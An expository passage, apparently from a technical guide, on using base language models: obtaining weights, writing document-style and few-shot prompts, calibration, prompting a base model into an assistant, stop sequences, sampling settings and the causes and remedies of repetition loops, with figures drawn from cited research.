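The loss of the weights mattered more for research. OpenAI's *davinci-002* describes a base model that was not trained to follow instructions and had a knowledge cutoff of September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. If the cutoff is accurate, the model's training data contained no ChatGPT text, which made it a useful baseline. OpenAI recommended replacing both davinci-002 and babbage-002 with gpt-5.4-mini or gpt-5-mini. These can do many of the same tasks, but they are assistants, so they can't replace a base model in an experiment. OpenAI also planned to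 shut down gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on the same day.

By November 2026, OpenAI no longer listed any of the three models among its upcoming shutdowns, which is consistent with their having been withdrawn. But its reference page for the completion interface still listed them as options that month. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, had already listed the two base models as retired, with a retirement date of 27 January 2025.

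### Running or renting a base model

The surest way to use a base model now is to download one. Prelude 9B, ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base, OLMo 2 and Pythia all have public weights, and a user who runs the model can decide exactly which tokens it receives. The main constraint is memory. At two bytes per parameter, a common precision, Prelude's 9 billion parameters take up about 18 gigabytes, which fits on one large graphics card. ERNIE's 280 billion parameters take up about 560 gigabytes. ERNIE uses only 14 billion of them for each token, which saves computation, but the rest still have to be available. People without such hardware can rent it by the hour.

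Some hosting companies also rent out models through a completion interface. Novita AI's *Create completion*, for example, documents one that accepts a prompt, a length limit and stop sequences, much as OpenAI's did. A model behind a completion interface may be fine-tuned, as InstructGPT was, so the user still has to check which weights the host is running.

Users can also check whether the software has added a template. OpenAI's responses include the number of tokens in the prompt, which is five for "Say this is a test", and other services with compatible interfaces often report it too. The user can count the prompt's tokens with the model's own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and compare the two numbers. One extra token is probably the marker for the start of a document. Ten or more would suggest that the software has added a chat template.

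## Writing a prompt that a base model continues usefully

A prompt for a base model should be the opening of a document whose most likely continuation is the text the user wants. It should also make other continuations unlikely, as Reynolds and McDonell argued in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021). In terms of the earlier sum over sources, a good prompt puts nearly all the probability on documents that continue with the text the user wants.

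One example is a prompt for GPT-3 that reads "Translate French to English:", followed by a French sentence. GPT-3 most often fails by writing another French sentence, because a passage for translation may well be longer than one sentence. Starting a new line after the French makes an English translation more likely. Asking for a translation of "this French sentence" helps further, as does putting the French in quotation marks, although the French could itself contain quoted speech. The most reliable version labels the sentence "French:" and ends with "English:" on a new line, since few documents would have more French after that label.

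### One request in four forms

The table below shows the moon landing request in four kinds of prompt. GPT-3 wrote the first result, and the others are predictions from the rule.

| Form | What the user types | Likely continuation | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare request | "Explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences." | More requests of the same kind | No explanation at all |
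| Titled document | The title "The Moon Landing for Young Readers", the name of a children's encyclopedia, and the words "In 1969," | A simple article | The article runs on, or turns into captions and quiz questions |
| Worked examples | Three other topics, each with a short explanation for a six-year-old, then "Topic: the moon landing" and "Explanation:" | One explanation of similar length | Details from the examples turn up in the answer, and a fifth topic follows it |
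| Dialogue transcript | A sentence introducing a patient teacher and a young child, then the child's question and "Teacher:" | An answer in spoken style | The child's next question follows |

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) reports that base models given a bare request tend to repeat the question, add further questions, supply background, or answer in a way people don't like. The other three prompt forms make an answer much more likely, but none makes the model stop after answering.

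A titled document suits long prose, where the exact length doesn't matter. Worked examples suit short outputs in a fixed format. A transcript suits a conversation, and it can also convey a manner that would take many instructions to describe. Reynolds and McDonell warned that telling GPT-3 to be thorough and to point out the user's mistakes could produce a comic dialogue in which the model always says the user is wrong. They expected a scene between a teacher and a student to work more reliably, because readers already know how a teacher behaves.

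### Few-shot prompting

Putting worked examples in the prompt is called few-shot prompting, and the paper that introduced GPT-3 in 2020 made it widely known. The examples change only the text that the model continues, not the model's parameters.

One of that paper's tests was French-to-English translation, scored by BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely the output's wording matches a human translation. In the figures that Reynolds and McDonell reproduce, a version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters scored 22.4 with no examples, 31.4 with one and 38.3 with 64.

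Nobody could learn French from 64 sentences, so the model must already have had most of the skill. Reynolds and McDonell concluded that the examples mainly showed GPT-3 which task to do. To test this, they gave Curie, another OpenAI model, only the language labels and the French sentence. Curie scored 33.3 with this prompt and 27.9 with a ten-example prompt in OpenAI's format.

Adding one example to the plain labels lowered the score to 27.6. From its outputs, the model seemed to have treated the example as an earlier part of the same story and carried its content into the translation. With ten examples, the score returned to 33.4. Ten unrelated pairs of sentences make it clear that the text is a list of translations, which is hard to tell from one pair.

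The experiment covered only one task. When Reynolds and McDonell repeated OpenAI's one-example test on Curie, they got 24.1 instead of 31.4, so their set-up was not equivalent to OpenAI's. The highest score in their comparison was OpenAI's 38.3, with 64 examples. The experiment shows that the model can do better without examples than OpenAI's prompts suggested, but it doesn't show that examples are useless. Reynolds and McDonell recommended examples for tasks with an unusual format, because such a format is hard to describe in words.

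### How examples bias the answer

Examples also influence the answer in ways the user doesn't intend. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) measured this in GPT-2 and three sizes of GPT-3. One task was to label film reviews as positive or negative, where guessing gets about 50% right. They drew ten random sets of four labelled reviews, put each set into every possible order, and measured the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 each time. Changing only the order could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. In a prompt with just two examples, a negative review followed by a positive one gave 88.5%, and the reverse order gave 51.3%.

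If the examples were independent pieces of evidence about the task, their order would make no difference under Bayes' rule. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues traced the instability to three biases:

- The model favours labels that occur often in the prompt. In a test of factual recall with four examples, 50.2% of its answers repeated one of the four example answers, though only 24.7% should have.
- It favours labels near the end. With three positive reviews followed by one negative review, it labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative.
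- It favours words that are common in its training text. When sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 equally common categories, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

These biases mostly shift the probabilities of the labels up or down by a similar amount for every input, so a user can estimate the shift and remove it. The method, which they called contextual calibration, replaces the real input with an empty one such as "N/A" and records the probability of each label. The user then divides:

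adjusted score of a label = P(label | examples, real input) / P(label | examples, "N/A")

When the prompt contained one pair of examples and the input was "N/A", GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%, which leaves 38.2% for "Negative". Suppose a real review gets 60% for "Positive" and 40% for "Negative". Dividing each probability by its "N/A" value gives 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for "Positive" and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for "Negative". The label changes to "Negative" because the review made "Positive" slightly less likely than "N/A" did.

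With four examples in the prompt, calibration raised the small GPT-3's average accuracy on film reviews from 59.1% to 79.9%. It raised the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3's accuracy on the same task only from 93.6% to 94.3%, but on a task with six types of question the larger model improved from 60.2% to 69.7%. The larger model was therefore less biased than the small one on the easy task, but it still had some bias.

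Calibration requires access to token probabilities. Without them, a user can give each label the same number of examples, mix their order, choose label words that are about equally common, and compare the results from several orders. It's worth repeating the comparison for each new model. EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, tried many prompts for labelling film reviews on five models and found almost no correlation between how well a prompt worked on one model and how well it worked on another. Noise may explain some of this result, since the weakest model averaged 51.9%, barely better than guessing.

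### Why a careless prompt gets a careless continuation

A prompt is also evidence about how competent its author is. Suppose careful and careless writers are equally common in the training text, and careless writers are ten times as likely to produce a prompt with several spelling mistakes. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a careless writer wrote such a prompt is 10/11, or about 91%. The model continues with the kind of text careless writers produce, including the errors, even if it can write better, because better text would be a less accurate prediction.

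In 2021, OpenAI found that Codex, a GPT model it had trained further on public code, wrote worse code when the prompt contained code with subtle bugs than when the prompt's code was correct. Adding an instruction to write correct code didn't close the gap. The gap was wider in larger models, which are better at recognizing what kind of file they are continuing and so match the buggy code more closely.

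Example answers that don't fit their questions can also make a base model's replies worse. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* using MT-Bench, a set of requests and follow-ups on which GPT-4 marks the replies from 1 to 10. The base model Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.25 on the first requests with no examples and 7.81 with six good ones. Moving each example answer down one place, so that it followed the wrong question, lowered the score to 2.13. Mistral 7B's score fell less, from 7.43 to 5.59, but was still lower than with no examples. Apparently, when no answer on the page fits its question, a base model becomes much more likely to continue with another that doesn't fit.

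Praising the imaginary author improves the output less than one might hope. Reynolds and McDonell wrote a prompt in which a "masterful French translator flawlessly translates" the phrase. It scored 26.5 on the smaller of their two models, three points more than the plain labels, but 32.9 on the larger model, slightly less than the labels' 33.3.

Another approach is to choose a kind of document in which the next part is nearly always correct. Janus, a pseudonymous writer who experimented with GPT-3 from 2020, found that it sorted lists of numbers better when the prompt resembled a tutorial for Python's list.sort() function, because such a page goes on to print the sorted list. Aivean's script *Evaluate Codex accuracy on random list sorting task* contains a similar prompt for Codex. The prompt explains the function in a few lines, shows a list of 20 random numbers and ends with "list.sort()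 =>", so only the output is missing.

The tutorial doesn't seem to help every model, since one that already recognizes the task gains little from a more elaborate description of it. In a later trial on lists of ten numbers, davinci-002 sorted about 60% correctly with or without the tutorial, and only about 25% after 32 worked examples. Mixtral 8x7B, a newer base model, did about equally well with all three prompts.

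### Making an assistant with a prompt alone

A long enough transcript can make a base model behave much like an assistant. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell and colleagues (2021) put fourteen conversations between a person and an always polite, helpful and accurate assistant before the user's message. They tested this prompt on base models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, using about 200 comparisons of their own on helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and other qualities.

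The prompt raised the scores, and larger models did better with it. Harmlessness improved too, although none of the fourteen conversations showed the assistant resisting a harmful request. This fits the idea that the model infers the speaker's character from context, since a polite and accurate speaker in ordinary text is probably also less likely to help with something cruel. Without the prompt, larger models wrote more toxic text than smaller ones. Adding it reduced toxicity after toxic prompts, and the reduction grew with model size.

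The prompt lowered the smaller models' scores on programming tests but raised those of the two largest. All the models still made up facts when people asked them questions. When contractors compared replies, a shorter prompt with one conversation seemed to do worse than the full prompt with fourteen conversations.

Fourteen conversations take up space that the user might need for other text, so Askell and colleagues also trained models to behave as if the prompt were there. They called this context distillation. It minimizes

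loss = KL(P₀(X | C) ‖ P(X))

where C is the prompt, X is ordinary text, P₀ is the original model, P is the model in training, and KL measures how far the second distribution is from the first. Training directly on the prompt would have a different effect. A model that reads the numbers 1 to 63 expects 64 next, but one trained on that list merely expects to see more lists of numbers. Contractors preferred the real prompt to the distilled model only about 53% of the time. A distilled model is no longer an untouched base model, however, and anyone studying pretraining should use the prompt instead.

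Lin and colleagues' method, URIAL, shortens the prompt to three examples. The prompt begins with a heading, "# Instruction", and a description of a helpful, respectful and honest assistant. Each example has a request under "# Query:" and a reply under "# Answer:". The requests are about torturing a friend who stole money, questioning a suspect without violating his rights, and types of renewable energy. The first reply declines and suggests other ways to deal with the anger. The other two greet the user and give a numbered list. The prompt is 1,011 tokens long and stays the same for every new request.

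Lin and colleagues compared it with simpler prompts on 1,000 requests. GPT-4 rated the replies to 800 ordinary requests from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT rated the safety of replies to 200 harmful ones. These are the averages over all six qualities.

| Base model | Headings only, no examples | URIAL with three examples | Fine-tuned version from the same developer |
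|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | Not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Llama 2 7B's responses had an average rating of 3.18 when the examples in the prompt had plain answers, and 3.72 when the examples were chosen for their similarity to each request. URIAL's fixed examples did better than both, so the style of the answers mattered more than the examples' relevance to the request. The safety rating rose from 1.57 to 4.29.

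Some of this gain is a matter of taste. Lin and colleagues wrote their answers in ChatGPT's style, and GPT-4 may well give higher marks to replies that resemble its own. Human judges agreed with the GPT-based comparisons 87.8% of the time, but people may like that style too. Lin and colleagues argue from these results that fine-tuning adds little beyond style. Testing that claim requires a closer comparison of base and fine-tuned models.

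### How well this works with newer models

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues repeated the URIAL test on MT-Bench with stronger models, including the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had given them access to.

| Base model | URIAL, first request | URIAL, follow-up | Assistant version, first request | Assistant version, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 5.09 | 8.96 | 8.51 |
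| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 5.31 | 8.27 | 7.73 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 8.28 | 7.14 | 8.78 | 8.25 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 5.04 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

URIAL still worked reasonably well on first requests, but it no longer matched the fine-tuned versions, and it fell far behind them on follow-ups. Lin and colleagues had reported, based on a case study, that URIAL could handle longer conversations. But all three examples in the URIAL prompt end after one exchange, so the prompt doesn't show how the assistant handles a second question. When Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues added a second exchange to each example, Llama 3.1 8B's score on follow-ups rose from 5.31 to 6.44.

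Removing the description of the assistant from the prompt made no significant difference. Keeping only the answers from the examples lowered the first score of Llama 3.1 8B from 6.95 to 6.83, while keeping only the questions lowered it to 4.48, well below the 6.25 it reached with no examples. A list of questions without answers has the same problem as the bare request.

The 6.25 figure is itself surprisingly high. It depended on the sampling settings, and Llama 3.1 is recent enough that its pretraining data may have included a lot of assistant text. A prompt helps less if the model was already trained on many documents of the right kind.

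Scores rose with more examples but levelled off after 10 to 30, even when the examples were good. Fine-tuning on the same small sets of high-quality examples gave almost identical scores on first requests but clearly better scores on follow-ups. So prompting can stand in for a small amount of fine-tuning when the user needs a single reply, but it is a weaker substitute in a conversation.

### When the model writes the user's next turn

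Even with a good transcript prompt, a base model often writes the user's next message after the assistant's reply, because most transcripts don't end after one answer.

Giles Thomas, in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 24* (2025), tested a short transcript prompt on several base models. The transcript described a very intelligent bot that always gives useful replies, and included a user's request for a synonym for "bright". The smallest GPT-2 wrote only the two speakers' names, alternating between them, and the largest wrote question marks for both speakers' lines. Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a newer model less than half the size of the largest GPT-2, replied that brightness is a synonym for illumination. It then wrote another user message repeating the question, and gave the same reply.

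Thomas concluded that a sufficiently advanced base model can work as a chatbot, and guessed that Qwen could do so because its training set was much larger. He noted that Qwen's model card had no mention of instruction training, but this is weak evidence that there was none, because Qwen2's developers had put instruction data into pretraining. His test also had only a few short outputs, and the first answer gave no synonym for "bright".

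The usual remedy is a stop sequence made of a line break and the user's label, such as "User:", which cuts off the invented message. Worked examples make this more reliable because the same label follows every answer in the prompt, and the model continues the pattern. Askell and colleagues left unprompted models out of their human comparisons because they expected those models to lose the dialogue format and rarely produce the stop sequence.

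The label should be one that wouldn't start a line within an answer. "Question:", for instance, would cut off a reply that contained a quiz. In prompts with several conversations, the same label can mark either a follow-up or the start of a new conversation. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues put a separating tag between conversations. This raised the follow-up score of Llama 3.1 8B from 6.43 to 6.71 with three added examples but made almost no difference with six.

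The program has to cut the reply before storing it. If an invented message stays in the conversation history, the next prompt will contain it, and the model will respond as if the user had written it.

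## Choosing sampling settings and avoiding repetition

The prompt determines the probabilities at each step, and the program picks a token using a rule the user chooses. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) shows how much this rule matters, using GPT-2 continuations of the opening of OpenAI's unicorn story. When the program searched for the most probable continuation, the text credited the study to a Mexican university and then kept repeating the university's name. When the program drew each token in proportion to its probability, the text described the unicorns as cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros" who say "Lunch, marge."

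### The main settings

At each position, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit, and a formula turns the logits into probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token:

next token = the x with the highest P(x | text so far)

Temperature changes how sharply the probabilities differ. With u_x for the logit of token x and τ for the temperature:

P_τ(x) = exp(u_x / τ) / sum over all tokens v of exp(u_v / τ)

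Sampling at temperature τ has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, a lower one shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, and a temperature close to 0 gives nearly the same result as greedy decoding.

Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both methods then rescale what is left:

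P′(x) = P(x) / (total probability of the kept tokens) if x is in the kept set, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the vocabulary has just five tokens, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05.

| Setting | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, all tokens kept | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
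| Temperature 2 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Top-k of 2 | 0.714 | 0.286 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p of 0.8 | 0.588 | 0.235 | 0.176 | 0 | 0 |

For the top-p row, A and B together reach only 0.7, so the program also keeps C, which brings the total to 0.85. It then divides each of the three probabilities by 0.85. For a temperature of 0.5, the program squares each of the five probabilities and divides each square by their sum. A's square is 0.25 and the sum is 0.325, so A's new probability is 0.77.

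When a user combines settings, the order in which the program applies them matters. If it applies a top-p of 0.8 and then a temperature of 0.5, three tokens remain, with probabilities 0.80, 0.13 and 0.07. If it applies the temperature first, A and B together pass 0.8, so only those two remain, with probabilities 0.86 and 0.14. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) reports that llama.cpp removes tokens first by default, while the transformers library applies the temperature first. The same settings can therefore produce different text in the two programs.

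### The danger of sampling everything

Small errors add up over a long text when each token is drawn from the model's full probabilities, even though this seems the most faithful way to use the model. Suppose each step has a 2% chance of producing a token that doesn't belong, independently of the other steps. The chance that a 100-token sample contains at least one such token is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. If a sampling rule cuts the chance per step to 0.1%, the chance for the whole sample falls to 10%.

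Holtzman and colleagues blamed the "unreliable tail" of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but whose combined probability is too high. One error also makes another more likely, because an out-of-place token suggests that the text comes from a careless source.

Top-k and top-p both cut off low-probability tokens, but only top-p adapts to the context. After "She went to the", hundreds of nouns are reasonable, and a top-k of 40 excludes most of them. After "the United States of", "America" is almost the only reasonable choice, yet the same setting keeps 39 other tokens and slightly raises their chances. Top-p keeps many tokens in the first case and perhaps one in the second.

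### Why the most probable text is repetitive

The most probable sequence can be very different from a typical one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable result of 100 flips is 100 heads, though a typical result has about 60. Holtzman and colleagues argued that language works similarly because people avoid stating the obvious, so human text keeps shifting from predictable words to less predictable, more informative ones. A program that always selects high-probability text leaves out these shifts.

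To test this, they had GPT-2 continue the openings of 5,000 web pages for up to 200 tokens under different settings. They compared the results with human text on perplexity, the exponential of the next-token loss. A perplexity of 12 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. They counted a text as looping if it ended with the same phrase of at least two tokens three or more times in a row. The last column gives HUSE, which uses people's ratings and the model's probabilities to score how hard it is to tell the output from human text. Higher is better.

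| Text | Perplexity | Ends in a loop | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.28% | |
| Greedy | 1.50 | 73.66% | |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 1.48 | 28.94% | |
| Full sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.67 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% | 0.79 |
| Top-k of 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
| Top-k of 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% | 0.08 |
| Top-k of 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% | 0.94 |
| Top-p of 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.97 |

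Beam search keeps several partial texts and extends the most probable ones, so it looks further ahead than greedy decoding. The model assigned its output a far higher probability than human text, so a failure to find the most probable text doesn't explain the poor writing. Beam search looped less than greedy decoding, but wider searches also produced shorter texts, which have less room for loops. With 64 or more candidates, GPT-2 stopped right after the unicorn prompt.

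Full sampling hardly ever looped, but its perplexity was nearly twice that of human text. A top-p of 0.95 came closest to human text on perplexity and had the best HUSE score, though a top-k of 640 was nearly as good. For the HUSE test, the researchers mixed 10% of the full distribution back into top-k and top-p, because cutting tokens off drove the scores to almost 0 even though people liked the text.

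Good sampling settings don't prevent a change of subject. One prompt was a sentence about young whales stranding on the coast of Western Australia. Beam search kept repeating that strandings had risen by more than 50 per cent. Full sampling invented a migrating animal, the "umidauda". Top-k of 640 jumped to the closure of a pumping station, and top-k of 40 with a temperature of 0.7 fell into a loop about a whale that fishermen had found. Top-p stayed readable but drifted from whales to birds. Its text starts with calves caught in nets, moves to the shrinking size of petrels, and ends with room for "a few new fowl".

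For long prose from a base model, a temperature of 1 and a top-p between 0.9 and 0.95 are a reasonable starting point, although the evidence comes from GPT-2 and newer models may need less truncation. Greedy decoding suits short answers with one correct form, where a stop sequence can end the text before a loop develops. Estimating how often a model does something, as in the empty-prompt test, requires a temperature of 1 and no truncation, because any other setting changes the frequencies. A low temperature reduces variety, and post-training can too, so a comparison between a base model and the assistant trained from it should use the same settings for both.

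### Changing the training objective

In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) attribute repetition to the next-token loss. They trained a model on Wikipedia articles and had it greedily continue 50-word passages for 100 words. Repeats made up 44.2% of the four-word sequences in these continuations, compared with 0.6% in human text. One continuation began by listing the languages in a song and then wrote "Portuguese" again and again.

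Their alternative, unlikelihood training, adds a penalty for giving probability to words that have already appeared:

loss at one step = −log P(correct word) − α × sum over c of log(1 − P(c))

Here c stands for each earlier word in the text except the correct next word, and α sets the weight of the penalty. An earlier word with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 × α to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds 0.01 × α. In a second stage, the model writes its own continuations, and the same kind of penalty applies to any word in a repeated sequence.

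The first stage reduced greedy repeats from 44.2% to 28.3%, and both stages together reduced them to 5.8%. Perplexity on real text rose only from 25.64 to 26.72. A short round of the second stage also cut GPT-2's repeats from 50.6% to 4.2%. When both models used beam search, crowdworkers preferred the retrained model's text to the original's 82% of the time. When the original model used a top-p of 0.9 instead, they preferred the retrained model's text 59% of the time, which was not statistically significant. A smaller group of language researchers preferred it 83% of the time in the same comparison.

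Two models can thus have almost the same prediction loss and still loop at very different rates. This doesn't refute the coin argument, because even a perfect predictor's most probable text could be repetitive. Unlikelihood training avoids that repetition by moving the model away from plain prediction.

### How a loop keeps itself going

Each repetition makes the next one more likely. Holtzman and colleagues found this for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including random ones. Jin Xu and colleagues measured the same effect for whole sentences in 2022, and Chen and Wang later measured it over 200 repetitions in eleven instruction-tuned models. After 200 repetitions, the odds in favor of a typical token continuing the loop ranged from about 400 to 1 in Llama 3.2 3B to about 66 million to 1 in Gemma 2 9B.

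The earlier formula for sources gives one reason to expect this. Suppose 1 document in 10,000 is repetitive, such as a log file or a page of spam. Each new line in these documents has a 90% chance of being a repeat, compared with 1% in ordinary documents. After one repeat, the probability that the text is a repetitive document is 0.9%. After two it is 45%, and after three it is 99%. So even if the model produced the first few repeats by chance, continuing to repeat is then an accurate prediction of how the document goes on.

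Researchers usually attribute this repetition to induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. They help a model reuse a name or follow the format of worked examples, but in a loop the same token follows every earlier occurrence, so they make the model more likely to repeat it.

Top-p can then remove every token that would end the loop. If the loop's next token has a probability of at least 0.9, a top-p of 0.9 keeps only that token and raises its probability to 1. A temperature of 0.7, applied before top-p, lowers this threshold from 0.9 to about 0.82. For example, if a loop has ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, full sampling gives it a 60% chance of completing one more round and a 0.6% chance of completing ten. With a top-p of 0.9 and no temperature change, the loop continues until the length limit unless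 one of those probabilities falls below 0.9.

Chen and Wang call this state a lock. After 200 repetitions, a top-p of 0.9 had locked between 71% and 100% of the test passages, depending on the model, while full sampling had locked none. But a loop can run for a long time without a lock. The table shows how many of 360 structured outputs, such as tables and lists, looped until they reached the length limit.

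| Setting | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's recommended settings (temperature 0.6 with truncation) | 59 | 54 |
| Temperature 0.6, all tokens kept | 53 | 40 |
| Temperature 1, all tokens kept | 24 | 0 |

The low temperature did more harm than the truncation. Raising the temperature, though, reduced the share of requested items that Llama produced from 66% to 47%. The reasoning about locks applies to any model, but these rates come from assistants and may differ for base models.

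### Training text or network

It is less clear why some models loop more readily than others. One explanation is repetition in the training text. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 on datasets sorted by repetitiveness, and the models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text. Another is the network itself, including components that copy earlier text, such as induction heads. The two explanations overlap, since other studies have found that repetition in the training text affects how induction heads form and how well they work.

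Vera Zúñiga (2026) compared 17 existing public models in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*. The test starts with two random tokens. The model greedily predicts a third token from those two, then a fourth from the second and third, and so on. Four of the models end up repeating a single token forever. These four were all trained on the Pile and are similar in size.

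| Model | Parameters | Runs reaching the model's most common endpoint | Runs stuck on a token that repeats itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160 million | 43% | 43% |
| GPT-Neo | 125 million | 46% | 5% |
| RWKV-4 | 169 million | 47% | 0% |
| Mamba | 130 million | 57% | 0% |

Pythia and RWKV-4 reached the same endpoint, a line break, about equally often, but only Pythia stayed there. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the training text determines which endpoint a model tends to reach, and something about the network determines whether it stays there. The type of network can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-Neo is a Transformer, like Pythia. The families also differ in their training schedules and other details that the comparison didn't control for.

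The test is also far from ordinary use. In an earlier study with the same method, widening the window to 16 tokens removed the effect in four of six models. Vera Zúñiga stresses that a comparison of finished models can't overturn an experiment that changed the training data. The comparison shows at most that training text and model size don't fully determine the result on this narrow measure. Li and colleagues' experiment remains the stronger evidence about generated text, and it doesn't rule out that the network matters too.

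### What a model does when it runs out of facts

Loops are also common when a prompt asks for more than the model knows. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) tested this by giving models the start of a list, such as "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", which has only five correct answers. They used greedy decoding to continue 95 such lists and marked each item as correct, invented or a repeat of an earlier item. The models included Pythia, OLMo and Llama, in both base and fine-tuned versions.

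Within a single list, a model typically gave correct items first, then invented ones, then repeats. The scoring explains part of this order, since an item can only count as a repeat if it has appeared before, but it doesn't explain why correct items came before invented ones. In longer texts, the decline was gradual. Models writing biographies began to restate earlier facts in slightly different words before they repeated whole sentences. After about 150 tokens, half of the tokens in the weaker models' biographies were distinct, compared with 70% to 80% in Wikipedia articles.

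Stronger models invented more items and repeated fewer. This happened both as Pythia models grew larger and as a single Pythia model was trained on more text. In lists about people who don't exist, such as a made-up manga artist, Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters invented about 15% of the items, while larger ones invented more than 30%. Asking for 25 items pushes a model towards repeating or inventing them, but the pattern remained when Ivgi and colleagues removed the number from the prompt. Without it, larger Pythia models repeated an average of 9.7 items and invented 6.2, while smaller ones repeated 16.4 and invented 2.9.

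At higher temperatures, Pythia 12B repeated itself less but made up more items and gave fewer correct ones. If the first token of a correct item has a probability of 0.51, greedy decoding always picks it, while sampling from the full distribution picks a different token 49% of the time. Raising the temperature to stop loops in a factual list may therefore replace obvious repetition with invented items that are hard to spot.

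When the prompt showed three short lists, each followed by a new topic, the Llama 2 and Llama 3 base models often moved on to another list, while Pythia and OLMo mostly kept inventing items. For a factual list, it is safer to show examples of lists that end, use a low temperature, and treat the first repeat as a sign that the items just before it may be invented.

### Loops in reasoning models

Loops became less common as models and their post-training improved, then returned in reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these models on problems from a high-school mathematics contest. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3 1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ 32B, the larger model whose outputs it was trained on, looped in 4%. The smaller model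 looped in 51% of its responses to harder problems and 13% of its responses to easier ones.

They traced this to errors in learning. Suppose the larger model takes a useful next step 70% of the time and restates a known fact the other 30%. If the smaller model can't distinguish the useful step from four wrong ones, it spreads the 70% over all five and gives each 14%. Restating the fact is easy to learn and keeps its 30%, so greedy decoding now picks it every time. The same could happen when a base model writes a list of facts. If many names are about equally plausible as the next item, a name already on the list may become the most probable.

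A higher temperature removed most of the loops, but the small models still wrote much longer responses than the larger one. The researchers consider temperature a stopgap because it helps a model leave a loop without making the useful step more probable.

### Repetition penalties

Most programs offer settings that lower the logits of tokens that have already appeared. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount, and a frequency penalty subtracts an amount for each earlier appearance. The older multiplicative penalty divides positive logits by a number such as 1.1 and multiplies negative logits by the same number.

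These penalties don't distinguish a loop from repetition that the text needs. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tests a multiplicative penalty of 1.30 on Gemma 4 E4B, a small assistant. On a prompt for Rust code, 22 of 30 outputs ran to the length limit with increasingly broken syntax. After using the command "writeln!" several times, the model switched to "writable!", which doesn't exist. The same penalty turned "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus". A penalty of 1.15 did no visible harm to the code, and the largest Gemma 4 model had no trouble with this prompt even at 1.30.

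A repetition penalty can cause a further problem for base models, because their prompts often rely on repeated labels. If the penalty also counts the prompt, it lowers the probability of labels such as "Answer:" and "User:" where the format requires them. The model may then never write the label that serves as the stop sequence.

A penalty can also be too weak to end a loop. With a top-p of 0.9, a loop locks when the next token's probability reaches 0.9. A presence penalty of 1 raises that threshold only to about 0.96, and many loops exceed it. In ten of the eleven models that Chen and Wang tested, this penalty left at least 77% of the passages locked. A frequency penalty of 0.5 over the last 64 tokens did only somewhat better. When it counted the whole text, no passages stayed locked, because the penalty kept growing with every repetition.

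### The DRY penalty

DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", penalizes a token only if it would extend a sequence that already occurs in the text. If the last n tokens match an earlier passage, DRY subtracts this amount from the logit of the token that came next in that passage:

penalty = 0.8 × 1.75^(n − 2), for n of at least 2

With llama.cpp's default values, the penalty is 0.8 for a match of two tokens, 4.3 for five and 70 for ten. A match can't extend across a line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk, so that necessary formatting can repeat.

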